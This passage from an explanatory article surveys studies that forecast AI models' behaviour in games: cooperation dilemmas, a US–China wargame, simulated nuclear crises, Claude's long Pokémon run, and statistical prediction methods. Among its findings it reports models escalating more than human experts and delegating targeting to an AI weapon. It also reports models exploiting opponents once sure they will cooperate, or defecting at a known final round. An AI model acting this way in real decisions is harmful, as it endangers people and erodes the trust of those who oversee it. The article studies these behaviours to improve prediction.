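A single forecast for all AI models would be less misleading for other kinds of play. In coordination games, all 25 models scored between 0.62 and 0.85, and their scores for competitiveness ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38. Affonso suggests that models learn the logic of games from similar training text, while each company's later training shapes how cooperative they are. The experiments are consistent with this but can't confirm it, since nobody outside the companies can vary the training and compare the results.

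Forecasters who know exactly which model will play also need to know the game. Three of these studies used Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Situation | Cooperation rate | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, 75% chance of ending | 2.2% | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
| Ten cooperation games together | 28.5% | Affonso |
| Common pool, private messages only | 31.5% | Seyedin and colleagues |
| Common pool, no messages, repeat run | 55.5% | Seyedin and colleagues |
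| Prisoner's dilemma, 25% chance of ending | 76.8% | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
| Prisoner's dilemma, 10% chance of ending | 85.2% | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
| Same, mainly against other language models | 92.5% | Payne and Alloui-Cros |
| Common pool, no messages, first run | 96% | Seyedin and colleagues |

The rates aren't strictly comparable, because any contribution to the pool counts as cooperation and the opponents differ. Still, the range for this one model is wider than the range across all 25 models in Affonso's study.

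### The assumption that models act as experts would

Another way to predict how an AI player will behave is to ask what a human expert would do in its place. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea with a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The October 2024 version covered 107 national security experts, and a later version covers 214, in 48 teams.

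Each team advised the US president in two stages. In the first, it set rules for opening fire and for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, after the weapon had misfired and caused Chinese casualties, it planned a response. Teams had 21 possible actions across the two stages. The researchers then had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate teams of experts in the same game, 80 times for each model.

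GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 actions at rates that were not significantly different from the experts'. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The experts' choices would therefore have been a misleading forecast for more than half of GPT-4o's actions. The more capable models resembled the experts less, but this may not be a general trend, since the comparison covers only three models from one company.

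Even these figures probably overstate how closely the models match human teams. For an action that about half of the teams take, a comparison of 48 human teams with 80 simulated ones can reliably detect only differences of roughly 18 percentage points or more, so some of the apparent matches may hide smaller differences. The researchers also told the models to imitate human teams as accurately as possible, and an agent playing to win might differ more.

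The models were more aggressive than the experts in some choices and less aggressive in others, so a forecaster who assumed only one of these patterns would have been wrong about some choices. All three models were more inclined than the experts to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing to let the AI weapon choose targets. Of the human teams that began with a de-escalatory approach, 65% turned aggressive in the second stage, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o.

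The models were also insensitive to differences in personality that matter a lot for people. Describing every member of a team as a strict pacifist or as an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference to what the simulated teams did. Longer simulated discussions, however, led to more aggressive choices. An expert imagining the decision from the inside would probably expect personality to matter more than the length of the discussion. This supports the earlier doubt about using human role-players to predict AI.

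Human averages are no more reliable as forecasts in simpler games. People cooperate in about 37% of one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, according to research that Affonso cites. Teo quotes a study in which GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time, but nearly all the models that Kundu and colleagues tested almost never cooperated.

### Forecasts made before the game

Studies that ask people to forecast a chatbot's choices before seeing them are rare. *Beliefs about Generative Artificial Intelligence in Economic Decisions* (2025) is a plan for such a study, registered in January 2025 before data collection. The study is designed to test whether people have accurate beliefs about how AI makes decisions involving risk, delayed rewards, other people's welfare and strategy. One of its hypotheses is that people wrongly expect AI to choose as they would.

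If that hypothesis is right, averaging the forecasts would remove only part of the error, because the average would still reflect how the forecasters themselves would play. The average would be accurate only for a model that cooperated about as often as they do.

In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Claude, GPT-5.2 and Gemini played against one another in simulated nuclear crises, and each predicted its opponent's next action every turn. Each action had a score on an escalation scale, where nuclear posturing was 175 and a strategic nuclear threat was 850. Claude's predictions were off by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

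Some surprises were much larger than these averages. In one game between Claude and GPT-5.2, a player signalled nuclear posturing and then made a strategic nuclear threat, a jump of 675 points. GPT-5.2's predictions of its opponents' aggression were also consistently too low, by an average of 43 points. A correction for that bias might stop working as soon as a new version of the opponent came out.

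## 2025 and 2026: public forecasts of Claude playing Pokémon

The chatbots in those experiments played short games. Claude took more than a year to finish Pokémon Red on a public livestream, so people could forecast its progress, watch what happened and forecast again.

David Hershey of Anthropic started the stream in February 2025, after the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Pokémon Red, the player explores a small world, trains creatures to fight, wins eight badges from "gym leaders" and then faces the champion. Hershey said in Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* that he returns to the project with every major new model. A new model usually starts the game from the beginning.

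*When will a Claude model think faster than its Pokemon character*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, describes how the stream works. In each step, Claude issues a command, the harness carries it out and takes a screenshot, and Claude thinks about its next move. The harness also reads some facts from the game's memory, because Claude misreads pixel art, and it includes notes and a navigation tool that can walk several squares at once. Hershey deliberately kept the harness simple. He told Engadget that he could easily have programmed a winning route, but that would only have tested whether Claude can follow instructions.

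Bradshaw (2025) reported in *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet won three badges in about 35,000 steps, or roughly 140 hours of play, in Anthropic's own test. Human players who log their times online take about 26 hours to finish the game. Claude's second run on the stream took 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave near the start, and ended after 35,000 steps with two badges.

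### Five people and a finish date

Metaculus opened the question *When will Claude Plays Pokemon beat the first Pokémon game?* (2025) on 11 March 2025. By 3 July, only five people had answered. Their pooled median was 13 July 2025, the middle half of the forecast ran from 12 June to 4 September, and they gave Claude a 4.9% chance of finishing after December.

Claude Opus 4.7 finished the game in May 2026, about ten months after the median forecast date. If we treat the forecast as a 95% chance that Claude would finish in 2025, its Brier score is 0.90, as bad as that of the superforecaster who gave AlphaGo a 5% chance against Lee Sedol.

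Some of the five forecasts were probably out of date by July. A quarter of the probability was still on dates before 12 June, when Claude was far from finishing the game, and between a quarter and a half in total was on dates that had already passed. Removing that portion would have raised the chance of a finish after December from 4.9% to between 6.5% and 10%, which is still far too low. By August, when eight people had answered, the Metaculus estimate had moved past the end of 2025.

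The forecasters also shared some of their evidence. After Claude won, someone who had followed the question wrote that the 2025 forecast had clearly overestimated Claude's speed, partly because of the progress reports and impressions they had regularly posted for the others. With only five to eight forecasters, one person's posts can influence nearly everyone.

At its early pace of three badges in 35,000 steps, Claude would have needed about 93,000 steps to win all eight. A trader on Manifold's *What will happen during the first run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) counted at least 5,000 steps a day, so this would have taken less than three weeks. A median date in July therefore allowed for some long delays, but the actual delays were longer.

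The estimate of 93,000 steps was fairly close. Opus 4.7 took about 112,000, according to Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), although it could press more buttons per step than earlier models. But *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* reports that four models released in between, Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, made no real progress beyond Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They reached the same part of the game faster and then got stuck there.

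### The 2026 question

The commenter who had posted the progress reports thought that the community was "doing great" on a new version of the question for 2026. Another reader found that the forecast had mostly pointed to May or June since February. Claude finished in May, which supports the commenter's claim to the extent that the central forecast was within about a month of the right answer some three months ahead.

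A single finish date can't establish that the forecast was well calibrated, which would also depend on how much probability the crowd gave to other dates. The question had also become easier. By early February Opus 4.5 had won all eight badges and was stuck in Victory Road, the last cave. Forecasters mainly had to predict when a newer model would solve the boulder puzzles there, rather than when Claude would get through more than half the game.

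One person's forecast also did well. In January 2026, *Hurtling through 2026* gave an 80% chance that by the end of the year AI would play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, at least as well as a typical ten-year-old, with no more help than Claude's harness provides. In August the author counted this as achieved, which gives a Brier score of 0.04. In June the Anthropic model Fable had finished the remake Pokémon FireRed in about 50 hours, which the author judged not far from a ten-year-old's time. Opus 4.7's win would hardly have been enough by itself, since it took months.

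### Eighteen small events

A finish date provides only one outcome, which is too few to test calibration. Manifold's *What will happen during the fourth run of Claude Plays Pokemon?* (2025) comes closer to a usable test because it let people bet on dozens of small events in the run that Opus 4 began in May 2025. About 110 people traded on it.

On 13 July, the 20 highest-priced answers still open ranged from 81% down to 19%. On 3 August, 18 of them were still open on Manifold. Nine had fallen by at least 12 percentage points, and the other nine by 7 points or less or not at all. These are some of them:

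| Event | 13 July | 3 August |
|---|---|---|
| Claude stands next to a sleeping Snorlax | 81% | 32% |
| Claude gets four gym badges | 73% | 37% |
| Claude enters Erika's gym | 71% | 24% |
| Claude gambles in the Game Corner | 71% | 29% |
| Spike, one of Claude's Pokémon, reaches level 25 | 55% | 39% |
| Claude obtains the Lift Key | 41% | 34% |
| Claude catches a Pikachu | 40% | 23% |
| Claude obtains the Silph Scope | 27% | 25% |

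The operators reset the game on 7 August. Under the Manifold market's rules, every answer still open at that point resolved as "no". The calculations below assume that none of the 18 events happened in the four days before the reset.

| July price | Events | Average price | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 4 | 74% | 0 | 2.20 |
| 40% to 55% | 6 | 46% | 0 | 1.26 |
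| Under 40% | 8 | 27% | 0 | 0.64 |

The July prices implied that about eight of the 18 events would happen, and none did. Their Brier score was 0.227, only slightly better than the 0.25 from always answering 50%. The August prices for the same events scored 0.087. Extremising the July prices by doubling their log-odds would have worsened their score to 0.246. This would have improved 13 prices, but the other five were above 50% and would have become much worse.

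Dropping two of the original 20 answers could make the traders look worse than they were, if those two events had happened. The first event, Claude beating Erika or obtaining the Lift Key by step 200,000, didn't happen, since no Claude model got past either obstacle before Opus 4.5. The second was the developer changing a section of the prompt called "Area Hints". With both answers included, the score is 0.21 if the section stayed the same and 0.24 if it changed.

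The list is still an unfair sample of the market. It leaves out events that had already happened by 13 July, such as Claude reaching Lavender Town and obtaining a bicycle, which traders may have forecast well in May. It also leaves out answers priced below 19%, and including those that failed would have improved the score. The highest prices at any moment tend to include some that are too high by chance. The market's creator also cancelled questions that were too much trouble to check, so only events that viewers could easily see counted.

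### When one obstacle decides many answers

A single reset stopped all 18 events, so their failure to happen is weaker evidence against the traders than 18 independent misses would be. If the events had been independent and the July prices correct, the chance that none would happen would have been about 1 in 120,000.

Traders could have been perfectly calibrated and still have faced a 19% chance that none of the 18 events would happen. This would be the case if there was a 19% chance that the run would end, or that Claude would get hopelessly stuck, before any of them happened. The Snorlax event had the highest price, at 81%, so 19% is the highest chance consistent with the prices. The right figure lies somewhere between 1 in 120,000 and 19%, depending on how strongly the events were linked. For the August prices, the same two calculations give about 1 in 470 and 56%.

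The formula given earlier for correlated forecasters also works for correlated questions. If the errors on these 18 questions had a correlation of 0.5 with one another, the questions would provide about as much evidence as two independent ones.

Another approach is to group the events that share an obstacle. To enter the gym of Erika, who normally awards the fourth badge, Claude had to cut down a tree that it kept failing to notice. To get the Silph Scope, it needed the Lift Key from the Team Rocket Hideout, a maze in the same city. If we count these four events as one question and use their average squared error, the overall score falls only from 0.227 to 0.209. Dependence between the events barely affects the score here, but it makes the score much weaker evidence of the traders' skill.

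Forecasts of linked events can also be checked against each other before the outcomes are known. On 3 August, traders gave Claude a 37% chance of a fourth badge but only a 24% chance of entering the gym where it would normally win one. The 13-point gap is hard to explain by the chance of Claude winning a different badge first, since that would have required a long detour through places it had not managed to reach. Few people may have been trading either answer, and with play money there is little reward for correcting such a mismatch.

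### What forecasters misjudged about Claude

The price of "four gym badges" fell from 73% on 13 July to 37% on 3 August. If the only news in that time was that Claude had not won the badge, the fall implies that traders in July gave Claude a 57% chance of winning it within those three weeks. Traders may have had other news, such as rumours that a new model and a reset were coming. But if this estimate is even roughly right, they badly underestimated how long Claude could stay stuck.

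Forecasters had some warning of long delays. Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent 78 hours in Mt. Moon on one run and about 69 on the next. Later delays were much longer. Opus 4.5 took 29,000 steps to reach an office building called Silph Co. and then about 50,000 to get through it. It was looking for a key card that lay on the floor, but it treated items on the floor as worthless. A mansion later in the game took another 112,000 steps. By early February 2026, the run had reached 230,000 steps, about 70% of them in those two buildings.

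When delays vary this much, the typical delay doesn't predict the total well. A forecaster could have been about right on most of the obstacles and still missed the finish date by months because of the delay in one building. The best forecast would probably have had a much wider range, with a substantial chance that Claude wouldn't finish in 2025.

But people also underestimated Claude. In early 2025, a trader on Manifold's market about the first run called the Safari Zone the "true AI run killer". This park charges for entry and limits how far players can walk, so Claude could run out of money before finding what it needed. Another trader thought Claude 3.7 Sonnet probably couldn't get through without very specific hints. That model never got far enough to try, but Opus 4.5 got through in about 8,000 steps by searching methodically and keeping good notes.

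Bradshaw had suggested something similar in June 2025, in the comments on Manifold's *Will an LLM become a Pokèmon Master by the end of 2025?* (2025). A more sceptical commenter had just said that Claude had "no chance" there without a map of the places it had explored, but Bradshaw thought Claude might manage by writing down its routes.

Persistence also helped at Erika's gym. *Insights into Claude Opus 4.5 from Pokémon* describes how Opus 4.5 spent about 8,000 steps circling the building, at times trying to cut through its roof. It then gave up, cleared the Team Rocket Hideout and returned more than 13,000 steps later, when it found the right tree almost at once. A person would have lost patience long before. Viewers who assumed Claude would never get past a puzzle because it had been stuck for weeks therefore made a different mistake from those who expected it to finish in July. Someone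 could easily make both mistakes by expecting Claude to solve a puzzle either soon or never.

### What forecasters misjudged about the operators

An event on Manifold's list could fail to happen because Claude took too long or because the operators ended the run too soon. Claude's slow progress seems to have been the main reason Opus 4 missed the fourth badge. Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 also failed to get past that part of the game, so Opus 4 would probably not have earned the badge with a few more weeks. Catching a Pikachu or renaming a Pokémon was much easier, and Opus 4 might well have done either if the run had continued. For those events, traders may mainly have misjudged the date of the reset.

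Resets were hard to predict. According to a commenter on Bradshaw's post, the first run was abandoned as hopeless after Claude had filled its notes with false beliefs about where it was. The stream's administrator polled viewers on whether to reset the game. Traders also disagreed about how a shutdown would affect their bets. One had bet that the stream would shut down for at least a week without Claude finishing, and assumed that a permanent shutdown would count. The market's creator said a shutdown would count only if the same game later resumed.

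Two separate questions could show whether traders had misjudged Claude or the operators of the stream. The first would be whether Claude will win a fourth badge within 50,000 steps, with all bets cancelled if the operators end the run before then. The second would be whether the operators will end the run before that point.

The operators also decide how much help Claude gets. Before Opus 4.5's run, they began labelling the floor tiles that spin the player around as obstacles, which made the Team Rocket Hideout easier. They also removed some help, including tailored prompts and, at some point, a second copy of Claude that reviewed the first one's play. For Opus 4.7, they added the zoom and screenshot tools described earlier and let it press a button repeatedly to get through dialogue and menus. Opus 4.7 could see the switches in Victory Road without zooming in, so the zoom tool probably wasn't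 decisive. The repeated presses may have mattered more because they left Claude more room to think about the puzzles.

Other developers gave their models much more help, and those models finished first. Manifold's *Will an LLM other than Claude beat Pokémon Red before Claude does?* stood at 44% on 1 March 2025, 38% on 10 March and 41% on 16 April, when only ten people had traded on it. The answer was yes by 12 June, after a trader reported on Manifold that OpenAI's o3 had finished the game. The 41% forecast has a Brier score of 0.35. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had already finished the nearly identical Pokémon Blue at the start of May, with a harness that recorded every part of the map it had seen.

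Later that year GPT-5 finished Red in 6,470 steps, compared with o3's 18,184, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Forecasters who expected AI in general to finish Pokémon quickly were therefore right. In March 2025, one commenter on Bradshaw's post had predicted that it would take less than three months. That was about right for language models with strong harnesses, but almost a year too early for Claude on Hershey's stream. Hershey had said publicly that he was not trying to build the best possible harness, so forecasters could have allowed for this.

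Operators' choices even determined whether a win counted, so bettors had to predict the market creator's ruling as well as the outcome of the game. The creator of the "Pokèmon Master" market rejected Gemini's first win because the operator had added a separate copy of Gemini for boulder puzzles partway through the run. When Gemini won again in June with that helper available from the start, the creator accepted the win and the market resolved as "yes". One critic objected that Gemini's automatic map was about a hundred times as much help as Claude's navigation tool, while the rules suggested that even twice as much might be too much.

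An extreme case came in September 2026, when a system called Jev finished Pokémon Red in under a week. Jev can only pick from a list of options and is not a language model. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 read the game log and rewrote those options whenever Jev got stuck, and that viewers sent in tips. The log of changes to the harness had 474 entries. Another developer first let Jev choose the buttons directly, and it never left the starting town.

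## 2025 and 2026: forecasts made from samples of an agent's own play

The traders who bet on Claude's Pokémon run had watched it play for weeks, but they still had to use their own judgment to predict how it would handle the next obstacle. Researchers have recently tried a more mechanical approach. They fit a statistical model to an agent's choices in some games, then use the model to predict the agent's choices in other games.

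In *Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents*, Za, Panos and Čuhel (2026) analysed more than 200,000 decisions by seven leading language models in game-theory scenarios. Their method needs to observe a model in only 5 to 10 scenarios before predicting its behaviour in others. It achieved an average R² of 0.51, and 0.70 at best. R² compares a forecaster's squared errors with those of someone who always predicts the average result:

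R² = 1 − (sum of squared forecast errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

R² is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for always predicting the average, and negative for anything worse. For yes-or-no events, it equals one minus the ratio of the forecast's Brier score to the base rate's. The ten invented forecasts used earlier had a Brier score of 0.194, compared with 0.250 for the base rate, so their R² is about 0.22.

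An R² of 0.51 leaves 49% of the variance unexplained, so the typical error is √0.49, or 70%, of the error from always predicting the average. If a model's cooperation rate has a standard deviation of 30 percentage points across scenarios, predicting the average would typically be off by 30 points and the method by about 21. At the best R² of 0.70, the method would be off by about 16. This improvement is useful given so few observations, but with an error of 21 points, a forecaster could still mistake an agent that cooperates half the time for one that cooperates 70% of the time.

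Only abstracts of this study seem to be public, and they leave out how the method turns a few scenarios into a forecast and whether the 0.51 refers to single choices or to average rates. The second omission matters because chance limits how well anyone can predict single choices. In the example above, if the average cooperation rate was 50%, even a forecaster who knew every rate exactly would reach an R² of only 0.36 on single choices. An earlier abstract gave only the best figure, 0.70, which makes the method look considerably more accurate than the average does.

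The abstracts do show why forecasters need a separate sample of play from each model. The same instructions to be rational had opposite effects on different model families, so a forecaster who measured the effect on one family and assumed it held for another could get even its direction wrong.

### From 16 games to the next decision

*Predicting Decisions of AI Agents from Limited Interaction through Text-Tabular Modeling* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) describes a comparable method in full. The method predicts whether an agent will accept an offer and what it will offer next, in two games where agents make offers and exchange messages. In the bargaining game, agents take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, and delay is costly. In the negotiation game, a seller and a buyer take turns proposing a price.

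The method turns each decision into a row of a table, with columns for the rules, the round, the offers so far and a numerical summary of the conversation. It then gives a small language model the same game and prompts it to predict what the agent will do. It discards the answer but adds the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, to the row. Finally, a prediction program compares the row with up to 3,000 decisions by 13 other models and with the agent's own decisions in a few games. A marker shows which rows belong to the agent.

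Shapira and colleagues tested the method on 91 agents from a student competition held in December 2025. All of the agents used Gemini 2.5 Flash or Flash-Lite, so they differed mainly in their harnesses. To measure how well the method predicted whether an agent would accept an offer, the researchers used AUC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of acceptance to a randomly chosen accepted offer than to a randomly chosen rejected one. Random guessing would score 0.5. In bargaining, the AUC rose from 0.67 without any of the agent's own games to 0.83 with 16 of them. In negotiation, it rose from 0.81 to 0.85.

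An agent's own record therefore helped much more in bargaining than in negotiation, where the state of the game and the habits of other models accounted for most of the method's predictive power. Removing the marker that identified the agent's own rows also lowered the AUC more in bargaining, from 0.83 to 0.78, than in negotiation, where it fell by only about 0.01.

AUC measures how well a method ranks accepted offers above rejected ones, not how accurate its probabilities are. A method that gave every accepted offer a 52% chance and every rejected offer 51% would have a perfect AUC, even though its probabilities would be far from the actual acceptance rates. The results for the size of the next offer are easier to interpret. With 16 games, the median R² in bargaining was about 0.68, and the typical error on a $10,000 split was $473, compared with $552 without the small model's internal state.

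### Inferring what an agent values

A record of an agent's offers helps to predict its later offers, but a forecaster may want to predict its behaviour in a different kind of game. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) do this in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* by estimating how much weight an agent gives to its own earnings, its partner's earnings, the inequality between the two, and the environment.

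A simplified example shows how choices reveal such weights. Suppose an agent gives weight *w* to its partner's earnings and 1 − *w* to its own, and cares about nothing else. Each token it contributes to a common pool returns 0.5 tokens to the agent and 1 to its partner. The agent has a net loss of 0.5 tokens, so contributing is worthwhile if *w* × 1 is greater than (1 − *w*) × 0.5, or *w* is above about 0.33. If the returns are 0.4 and 0.7, *w* must be above about 0.46. An agent that contributes in the first case but not the second has a *w* between these two values. In a third game with returns of 0.8 and 0.6, contributing is worthwhile if *w* is above 0.25, so we can predict that the agent will contribute.

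Real agents are less consistent, so Abels and colleagues also estimate how far ahead an agent plans, how much it discounts later rounds, how strongly it tends to repeat itself, how closely it follows its preferences and how often it chooses at random. For each combination of weights and these habits, the method calculates the probability of every choice the agent made. Combinations that make the observed choices more probable count for more in the forecast.

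The researchers applied this method to three open models with 24 sets of instructions about what to value. The models played three games: one about contributing to a common pool, one about averting a shared loss and one about using a resource without exhausting it. Applying the method to one game helped to predict choices in the others. Standard tests of preferences, in which the models chose between fixed sets of outcomes without having to consider an opponent's reaction, did not predict play consistently. Someone who can make only a limited number of observations of an agent should probably watch it play games rather than give it such tests.

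However, the experiment removed one major difficulty by using a scripted program as the partner and disclosing its rule in the prompt. In most games, an agent's choice also depends on what it expects the other player to do, and forecasters would have to estimate that expectation too.

### Predictions frozen before the matches

*GENSTRAT* (Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues, 2026) tests advance forecasts of playing strength. The researchers wrote a program that generates new two-player betting games, somewhat like poker but with their own cards, stages and rules. Twelve models played 50 of these games in over 40,000 matches of one deal each. The researchers estimated each model's strength as its average advantage in chips per game, adjusted for the strength of its opponents.

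They then generated ten new games, predicted the models' strength in them from the first 50, and froze the predictions before any of the 440 new matches. These are the results for the ten models that took part:

| Model | Strength in the first 50 games | Strength in the ten new games |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.52 |
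| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.69 |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.47 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −1.76 |

The rank correlation between prediction and result was 0.96. It compares only the order of the models, and is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. For ten models it equals 1 − 6*D*/990, where *D* is the sum of the squared changes in rank. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from fifth to third, and the two models it overtook each fell by one place, so *D* = 4 + 1 + 1 = 6 and the correlation is 0.96.

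Part of this was easy to predict, because the models fall into a stronger and a weaker half. Someone who knew only which five models were stronger and ordered each half at random would get an average correlation of about 0.76.

The other figure, a calibration slope of 0.81, measures how well the forecast predicted the size of the gaps between models. It is the slope of a straight line fitted to the models' actual strengths plotted against their predicted strengths. With a slope of 1, models predicted to be one chip apart would be one chip apart on average. At 0.81, the actual gaps were about a fifth smaller than predicted, so the predictions were slightly too extreme. The 95% confidence interval, 0.38 to 1.21, includes 1 but also includes slopes at which the predictions would have exaggerated the gaps more than twofold.

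The slope is below 1 because of one model, Llama 3.3 70B, which lost less heavily in the new games. A line through the ten pairs of figures in the table also has a slope of 0.81, but without that model the slope is about 1.19, so the gaps between the other nine models were, if anything, larger than predicted. These slopes measure the calibration of predicted amounts, not of probabilities.

The ranking also held in six games of a different kind that Shadarevian and colleagues built, including a board game, a market and a contract negotiation. The rank correlation with the original 50 games was 0.66 to 0.88 for each new game and 0.95 for the six combined. LMArena, a general ranking of chatbots, had a correlation of only 0.72 with the combined results. Earlier play predicted strength in the new games better than general ability did, which fits the weak link between scores on standard tests and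 results in Pokémon battles.

### Why strength is easier to predict than a single choice

Strength is an average over many choices, so a model's unexpectedly good and bad moves tend to cancel out. When the forecast is of a single choice, nothing offsets an unexpected move. If mistakes are independent, a forecaster who is right about each choice 95% of the time will predict all ten choices in a run correctly only about 60% of the time.

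Two equally strong players can also make different moves. Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the games, so they could check which moves were optimal. When GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.1 Pro chose different moves in a solved game, both moves were optimal 83% of the time. In such cases, a forecaster could predict the wrong move and still be right about how well the model would do.

How a model's strength varies from game to game is also much harder to predict than its average strength. The researchers tried to predict this variation for each model from measured features of the games, such as how much a good decision depends on what happens later in the deal. The R² on held-out games ranged from −0.02 for DeepSeek V3.1 to 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B. GPT-6 Astra, which ranked first overall, did badly in a small three-card game. It worked out the textbook strategy, which includes bluffing, but Llama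 3.3 70B called every time it bluffed.

Chance adds to the difficulty, because the models did not always give the same answer to the same prompt. When given a prompt twice, they repeated their answer 88% to 97% of the time, so someone who has seen a model's answer to a prompt can usually predict its next answer to that prompt. It is harder to predict a model's answers to prompts that nobody has tried.

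### Asking for a reply to every possible last round

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, forecasters can reduce the number of untried prompts to almost none. Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, start from the fact that a round has only four possible results: both players cooperate, both defect, or one of them exploits the other. They described each result to a model as the previous round and asked for its next move, 50 times for each result. They also asked 50 times for its opening move. The prompts called the options L and R, and didn't name the game. These are the cooperation rates for four of the five models:

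| Model | Opening move | After both cooperated | After the other player exploited it | After it exploited the other player | After both defected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82% | 100% | 0% | 2% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100% | 100% | 26% | 98% | 56% |

From such a row we can calculate how the model would play against any opponent whose rule we know, including one it has never met. The simplest case is an opponent who always cooperates. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability *a* if it cooperated in the last round, and with probability *b* if it defected. In the long run, its cooperation rate *c* must be the same from one round to the next:

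*c* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*b*, which gives *c* = *b* / (1 − *a* + *b*)

If *a* is 0.9 and *b* is 0.3, the long-run rate is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. If *a* is 0.95 instead, the rate is 0.3/0.35, or about 86%. A difference of five percentage points in one reply changes the forecast by about 11 points.

Fifty answers are too few to measure *a* that precisely. If an agent cooperates 45 times out of 50, the 95% confidence interval for *a* runs from about 0.79 to 0.96, so the forecast ranges from about 58% to 87%, even if we know *b* exactly. Estimating *a* to within 2.5 percentage points would take about 550 answers.

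The same formula works for an opponent who always defects, with *a* as the agent's reply after the opponent exploits it and *b* as its reply after both defect. By this calculation, Claude Sonnet 4 would cooperate 50% of the time in the long run, Llama 3.3 70B 43%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 30% and GPT-4o 0%. Against an opponent who always cooperates, three of the four would cooperate in every round, and Gemini 2.5 Pro would do so in every game it opened by cooperating. A forecaster who watched only friendly games would therefore learn almost nothing about how the agents differ against a hostile opponent. Asking each agent for its reply to every situation reveals those differences without waiting for the situations to arise.

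If both players' replies depend on the last round, the calculation has to track all four possible results of a round. Multiplying the players' probabilities after each result gives the chance of each result in the next round, and applying these chances round by round gives the expected play in any round.

Long-run cooperation rates can mislead when games are short. Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies imply that it would eventually cooperate all the time with a partner who always cooperates. But it opens by defecting 18% of the time, and after that it has only a 2% chance per round of switching to cooperation, so its expected cooperation rate over ten rounds is about 84%.

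The forecast for GPT-4o has a larger uncertainty that its row doesn't show. GPT-4o always cooperated after mutual cooperation and never after exploiting the other player, so the calculation depends entirely on its opening move and predicts 100% cooperation. But 50 cooperative answers out of 50 are also quite likely if the true rate after mutual cooperation is 99%. GPT-4o would then eventually defect and never cooperate again, so its long-run cooperation rate would be zero.

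Willis, Du and Leibo (2025) tried a variant in which models write down a complete strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. If a program then follows that strategy exactly, its moves are easy to predict. Shadarevian and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write programs for their betting games, and independent readers who saw only descriptions of the programs predicted the move correctly in all 755 situations tested. But a model that chooses each move as it plays may not follow the strategy it would write down.

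### Agents that remember more than one round

The calculation assumes that only the last round matters. When Pal and colleagues described the last two rounds instead of one, Claude Sonnet 4 defected after a round of mutual cooperation if the other player had exploited it in the round before that. A forecast based on its replies to a single round would miss this pattern.

GPT-5's behaviour also depended on how many rounds were left. When the models played each other in games they knew would last exactly ten rounds, four of the five cooperated in every round, but GPT-5 defected in the last round of every game it played. No one could have predicted this from its replies to a neutral prompt about "several rounds".

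*Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) gives a more extreme example. A small reasoning model from DeepSeek played 30-round games against an opponent that always cooperated. In one game, the model cooperated for seven rounds and then defected for the remaining 23. Every round before the switch had ended in mutual cooperation, so a strategy based only on the previous round's outcome could have produced the switch only by chance. The researchers' analysis of the model's reasoning in such games suggests that it becomes much more likely to defect once it concludes that the opponent will cooperate regardless. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first seven rounds would have predicted 100% cooperation, but the model cooperated in only 23% of the game's rounds.

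### When the prompt changes

Samples can also mislead when the forecast is for a different prompt from the one used to collect them. Ye and colleagues' experiment with layouts was one example, and Pal and colleagues found that one extra sentence can change how a model plays. When they added an instruction telling each model to maximise its own points, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro switched to defecting almost always. Llama 3.3 70B became less forgiving but still cooperated with partners who cooperated.

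Even a change to a sentence that gave no advice affected Llama's play. When the researchers replaced the prompt's mention of several rounds with a statement that the game had a 1% chance of ending after each round, Llama stopped forgiving defections. Its predicted cooperation rate against a constant defector would fall from 43% to zero.

The size of the numbers in the prompt can also matter. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) had five models play ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. The prompts presented the payoffs as penalties of 0, 2, 6 and 10, which the researchers multiplied by factors from 0.01 to 1,000. In theory, this should not affect an agent that aims only to minimise its penalties, just as stating prices in cents instead of dollars does not change what things cost.

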